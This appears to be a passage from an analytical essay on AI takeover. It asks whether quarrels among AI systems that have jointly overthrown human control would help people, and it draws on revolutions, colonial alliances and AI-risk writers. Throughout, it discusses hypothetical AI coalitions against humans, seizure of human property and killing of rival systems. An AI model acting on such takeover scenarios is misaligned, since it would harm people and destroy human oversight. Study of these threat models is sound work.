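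| Promises that do not bind | Strong; stronger partners in China and Nicaragua broke or rewrote agreed rules | No authority above the winners | High if they cannot verify one another's goals; low if they can and complete a merger |
| Unequal or shifting power | Strong on who wins; weaker on how harshly they treat the losers | Captured data centres or faster self-improvement | Moderate; copying and mutual dependence could keep power level |
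| Partners who help to remove one another | Strong in Iran; some support in Russia and Egypt | Deals between some AI systems against others | Low to moderate; a shared fear of being next could prevent it |
| War or emergency | Weak for the first removals; stronger for later repression | Human resistance and AI systems still loyal to people | Moderate in a long struggle; low after a quick takeover |
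| Fear of death | Plausible, but hard to separate from ambition | Loss of every copy, and with it the system's goal | Low for a single copy; moderate for all copies |

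## What a falling-out among victorious AI systems would mean for people

By the time victorious AI systems fell out, people would already have lost control. Some writers think the fear of such a quarrel would make AI systems careful with human lives and property. Others think the quarrel would come too late to help people, or that people could survive it as partners of one side.

### The fear of being next

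Assadi expects AI systems to leave human property alone because they would fear that their own would be taken next. Even a system that kept its property would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing. He compares the systems to Martin Niemöller, the German pastor known for the lines that begin "First they came for". Niemöller supported Hitler at first and turned against him after the regime went after members of his own congregation.

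Daniel Filan questioned Assadi about this in a podcast interview, *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Assadi imagined a future with weak, medium and strong AI systems, in which people do no useful work and live off what they own. If the stronger systems took everything from people, the weak ones would see that they were now at the bottom. They might refuse to work for the same wages, in a kind of general strike. The strongest systems might have nothing to fear for themselves, but their labour costs would rise.

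Filan then supposed that the strongest systems did 60 percent of the work and the weaker ones 40 percent. The strongest could kill the others and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replied that the weaker systems might wreck the computers first. Small, cheap models might also always be best for simple jobs, and then the winners would have to build new ones. Filan thought owners would guard valuable computers more closely, and the two men left the question open.

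Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI developers and so gains from faster AI progress. That is a reason to check his assumptions carefully, but it doesn't make his argument wrong.

He also credits an earlier version of the idea to Hanson, whose *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson thought people could do well if the robots used the same law among themselves as with people.

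In another post, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson argued that fear of a slippery slope makes the first attack on any group much riskier. A group with many ties to the rest of society would hear of the plan early and could retaliate or "suggest other groups to eat instead." But if threatened groups save themselves by offering up others, their fear doesn't protect the weakest. In Iran, much of the left was glad to see the liberals fall first.

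### Where AI systems might draw the line

Filan objected that property rights are valuable because they encourage useful work. AI systems could therefore stop respecting the rights of everyone who does none, and weak systems would be safe as long as they were still useful. Assadi answered that the weak systems would probably become obsolete and live on their savings, just as people would. They would then regret having helped set a precedent for killing the useless and taking their property. Filan accepted that AI would probably keep improving, but he thought AI systems might be easier to upgrade than people, and an old system that could always catch up would have less to fear.

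Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) warns of human extinction, draw the line between AI systems and humans. In an online supplement, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, they point out that nobody calls a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn. AI systems could likewise respect one another's property and take ours. This objection is harder for Assadi to answer, because an AI system can become obsolete but can't become human. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI systems may be able to inspect one another's minds, and so would not have to judge a partner's honesty by how it treated people.

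Assadi replies that people don't trade with ants because we can't explain an offer to them, whereas AI systems can talk to us. Amazon is far more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't take his stall, and both are subject to the same law. This reply works well for a peaceful economy that includes both people and AI systems, but it is much weaker after a takeover, because AI systems that had overthrown human control together would already have set themselves apart from people.

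Filan also asked why people don't spare pigs to set a good example for future AI systems. Assadi said that most people have never considered the idea, while AI systems will know that more advanced ones are coming. But people who work on AI risk have had years to consider it, and Filan's impression was that most of them still eat meat. A podcast host's impression is weak evidence, but it concerns one of the few groups that could have acted on this reasoning.

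Russia offers better evidence, though it is mixed. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks seized factories and took grain from the peasants. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest fell by 40 percent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. The civil war caused part of this collapse, but Lenin did retreat from the policy. Still, the harm had not stopped him from trying it, and his party stayed in power. His partners were right to fear that they would be next, but they rarely joined forces in time to do anything about it.

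One seizure could also set off others. Filan suggested that each AI system might have a 0.5 percent chance of starting one. If 100 such systems decided independently, the chance that at least one would start a seizure is about 39 percent. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and hoped that AI systems would police one another.

That hope depends on what the strongest systems want. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that law protects the weak only while a majority, weighted by power, stays committed to it. It examines whether people stay committed for reasons that would apply to any agent, or because of human traits such as empathy and conformity. If the commitment depends on human traits, AI systems might not share it.

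Assadi estimates a 5 to 10 percent chance of human extinction or enslavement if AI systems receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. His main worry is still a system or group strong enough not to need anyone else.

### Quarrels that come too late

The monarchy did not return to Russia when the Bolsheviks turned on the Left SRs, or to Iran when the clergy destroyed the MEK. Old regimes do sometimes come back, usually where their armed forces survived the revolution. After a complete AI takeover, people would have no armed forces of their own.

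Invaders can fight one another and still conquer a country. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, describes how small European forces came to dominate much larger populations. He warns that he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI. In Peru, the Spanish ruled through Manco Inca, a puppet emperor who escaped and led a rebellion. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, Cuzco. The Spanish then fought among themselves and put down more revolts, and by 1572 they controlled the whole region.

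Manco tried to make use of their quarrel by sheltering several Spaniards from a losing faction, some of whom had helped kill Francisco Pizarro, the leader of the conquest. In about 1544 they murdered Manco, apparently hoping to earn a pardon from the Spanish authorities.

An independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572, and fighting among the Spanish probably helped it last that long. A quarrel among the victors can therefore help the defeated survive, even if it never returns them to power. But the Spanish had many local allies, and epidemics had weakened their opponents, so it is hard to tell from Peru what divided invaders can achieve.

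People would gain most from a quarrel that broke out before the takeover was complete. Chiang Kai-shek attacked his Communist allies while the warlords still held Beijing, and AI partners might also turn on each other early. If the AI systems still needed people to run power stations and make computer chips, people could cut off one side or bargain with the other. In Cuba in 1934 and Egypt in 2013, armies left over from the old regimes used splits among the revolutionaries to take power. The longer people kept a comparable source of power, the more a falling-out could help them.

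### People as junior partners

The commenter on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* who compared misaligned AI systems to the Axis powers also expects people to have allies from the start. The commenter thinks AI systems partly aligned with human interests would naturally form a coalition, much as the Allies did around democracy, and the misaligned systems would form another in response.

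Ruthenis asked how often clever alliances had left colonised peoples better off. The commenter pointed to the Cherokees, who did much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, probably in part because of the allies they chose.

The Second World War is a mixed precedent for a weak partner. The Allies could hardly have won without the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy. Britain declared war in 1939 over the invasion of Poland, and Polish troops fought beside the British until the end, but the peace left Poland under Soviet domination. Britain and the United States objected but did not go to war over it. France, which Germany had defeated in 1940, did much better, gaining an occupation zone in Germany and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

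Other junior partners had similarly uneven fates.

| Junior partner | What it did for the stronger side | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala, in Mexico | Supplied many of the soldiers who helped Cortés defeat the Aztecs | Kept some land and privileges under Spanish rule |
| Mohegans, in New England | Fought beside English colonists against the Pequot in 1637 and the Narragansett in 1675 | Survived as a people but lost most of their land |
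| Narragansett, in New England | Joined the English against the Pequot in 1637 | The colonists attacked them in 1675 and killed hundreds |
| Cherokees, in the American South | Fought under Andrew Jackson against a hostile part of the Creek nation in 1814 | President Jackson backed their removal, and thousands died after the army expelled them in 1838 |

These examples can't give a survival rate, because the result depends on which cases are chosen, and adding the Tudeh would make it look worse. They do show that helping the winner did not guarantee a weak partner lasting protection. Jackson, for example, took the Cherokees' country even though he had commanded Cherokee fighters in battle.

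Assadi thinks writers on AI risk exaggerate how often conquerors took everything. The British, for instance, let some Indian royal houses keep their lands. He told Filan that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because this made Mexico easier to govern. He also said the Mongols had planned to kill the Chinese and turn their farmland into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, suggested taxing them instead.

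In each of these cases the conquerors spared people who were useful for governing or paying taxes, but advanced AI systems might not need humans for either. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) fears that democratic protections, which developed while the rich and powerful needed other people's work, could break down once AI and robots end that need. He calls this a tail risk and is writing about human elites, but a junior partner of AI systems would face the same problem.

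Assadi accepts that Tasmania comes closest to total seizure. He says the gap in technology was enormous, the colonists and the Aboriginal Tasmanians had never shared a system of property, and there was no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. But in the early 1830s a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the survivors to leave for Flinders Island, where many of them died. Negotiation was evidently possible, but the Tasmanians had no way to make the colonists treat them decently afterwards.

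### What could protect a weak partner

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that trade could keep the peace between people and advanced AI systems. They argue that under current law, each side would do best by destroying the other first. A treaty against this would not be credible, because if one side broke it, the other would not survive to sue. Smaller bargains are easier to enforce. People might provide computing power in return for a cure for a disease. If both sides expect many such bargains, peace becomes worth more to them than victory. Salib and Goldstein want to set up this system of trade while human courts still have power, and it would be much harder to start after a takeover.

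They also argue that people could have something to sell even if AI systems were better at every job. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 programs or make 10 repairs, while a person can write one program or make one repair. The AI system gives up 10 programs for each repair it makes, so it gains by giving a person 5 programs in exchange for a repair. Trade is therefore better for the system than leaving the person alone, but robbery might be better still. If the land and energy that support the person could run a second AI system making 10 repairs an hour, the first system would gain more by taking that land and energy.

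A balance of power might protect people who had nothing to sell. Suppose that in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, two AI systems have powers of 5 and 4.9 and people have 0.5. As with the factions of 5, 4 and 3, no pair can safely remove the third player, so people keep their place despite having less than 5 percent of the total power. But if the leading system grew beyond 5.4, it could remove everyone else alone. People would be relying on the two systems staying nearly tied while both tried to get ahead, and on neither starting a fight without an ally's consent.

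A partner that cared about people for their own sake would be safer, since it would not need another reason to keep them. But people would have to pick the right partner, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could tell a trustworthy AI design from one meant to cheat them. Even a partner that cared about people might not care enough. Britain cared about Poland, but in 1945 it cared more about avoiding war with the Soviet Union.

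### Harm to bystanders

People could suffer badly in a war between AI systems even if neither side wanted to hurt them. After Afghan rebel groups took Kabul in 1992, they fought over the city for years, and their shelling killed thousands of civilians. AI systems at war would have good reason to attack power grids, communication networks and data centres, all of which people also need. If weaker systems destroyed their own computers to keep them from an attacker, as Assadi suggests they might, any hospital or water supply that relied on those computers could fail too.

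Rational rivals should usually prefer a settlement. Suppose two AI systems are fighting over 100 units of resources, the first has a 60 percent chance of winning, and the war would destroy 20 units. War is worth an average of 48 units to the first system and 32 to the second, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives the first between 48 and 68 units. Assadi gives two reasons such bargains fail even between rational parties. Each side may be unable to prove its strength without giving away an advantage, and both face the commitment problem.

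The 20 units in this example include only what the AI systems value. If the war also ruined farmland that neither system wanted, people might starve, but the systems would have no additional reason to make peace.

Joining one side could also make people a target, especially if they ran its power stations. Staying neutral might not protect them. The Narragansett were officially neutral when the colonists attacked them in 1675. A settlement between the AI systems would spare people the war, but the two sides could reach it by giving each other land and resources that people still held. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler attended.
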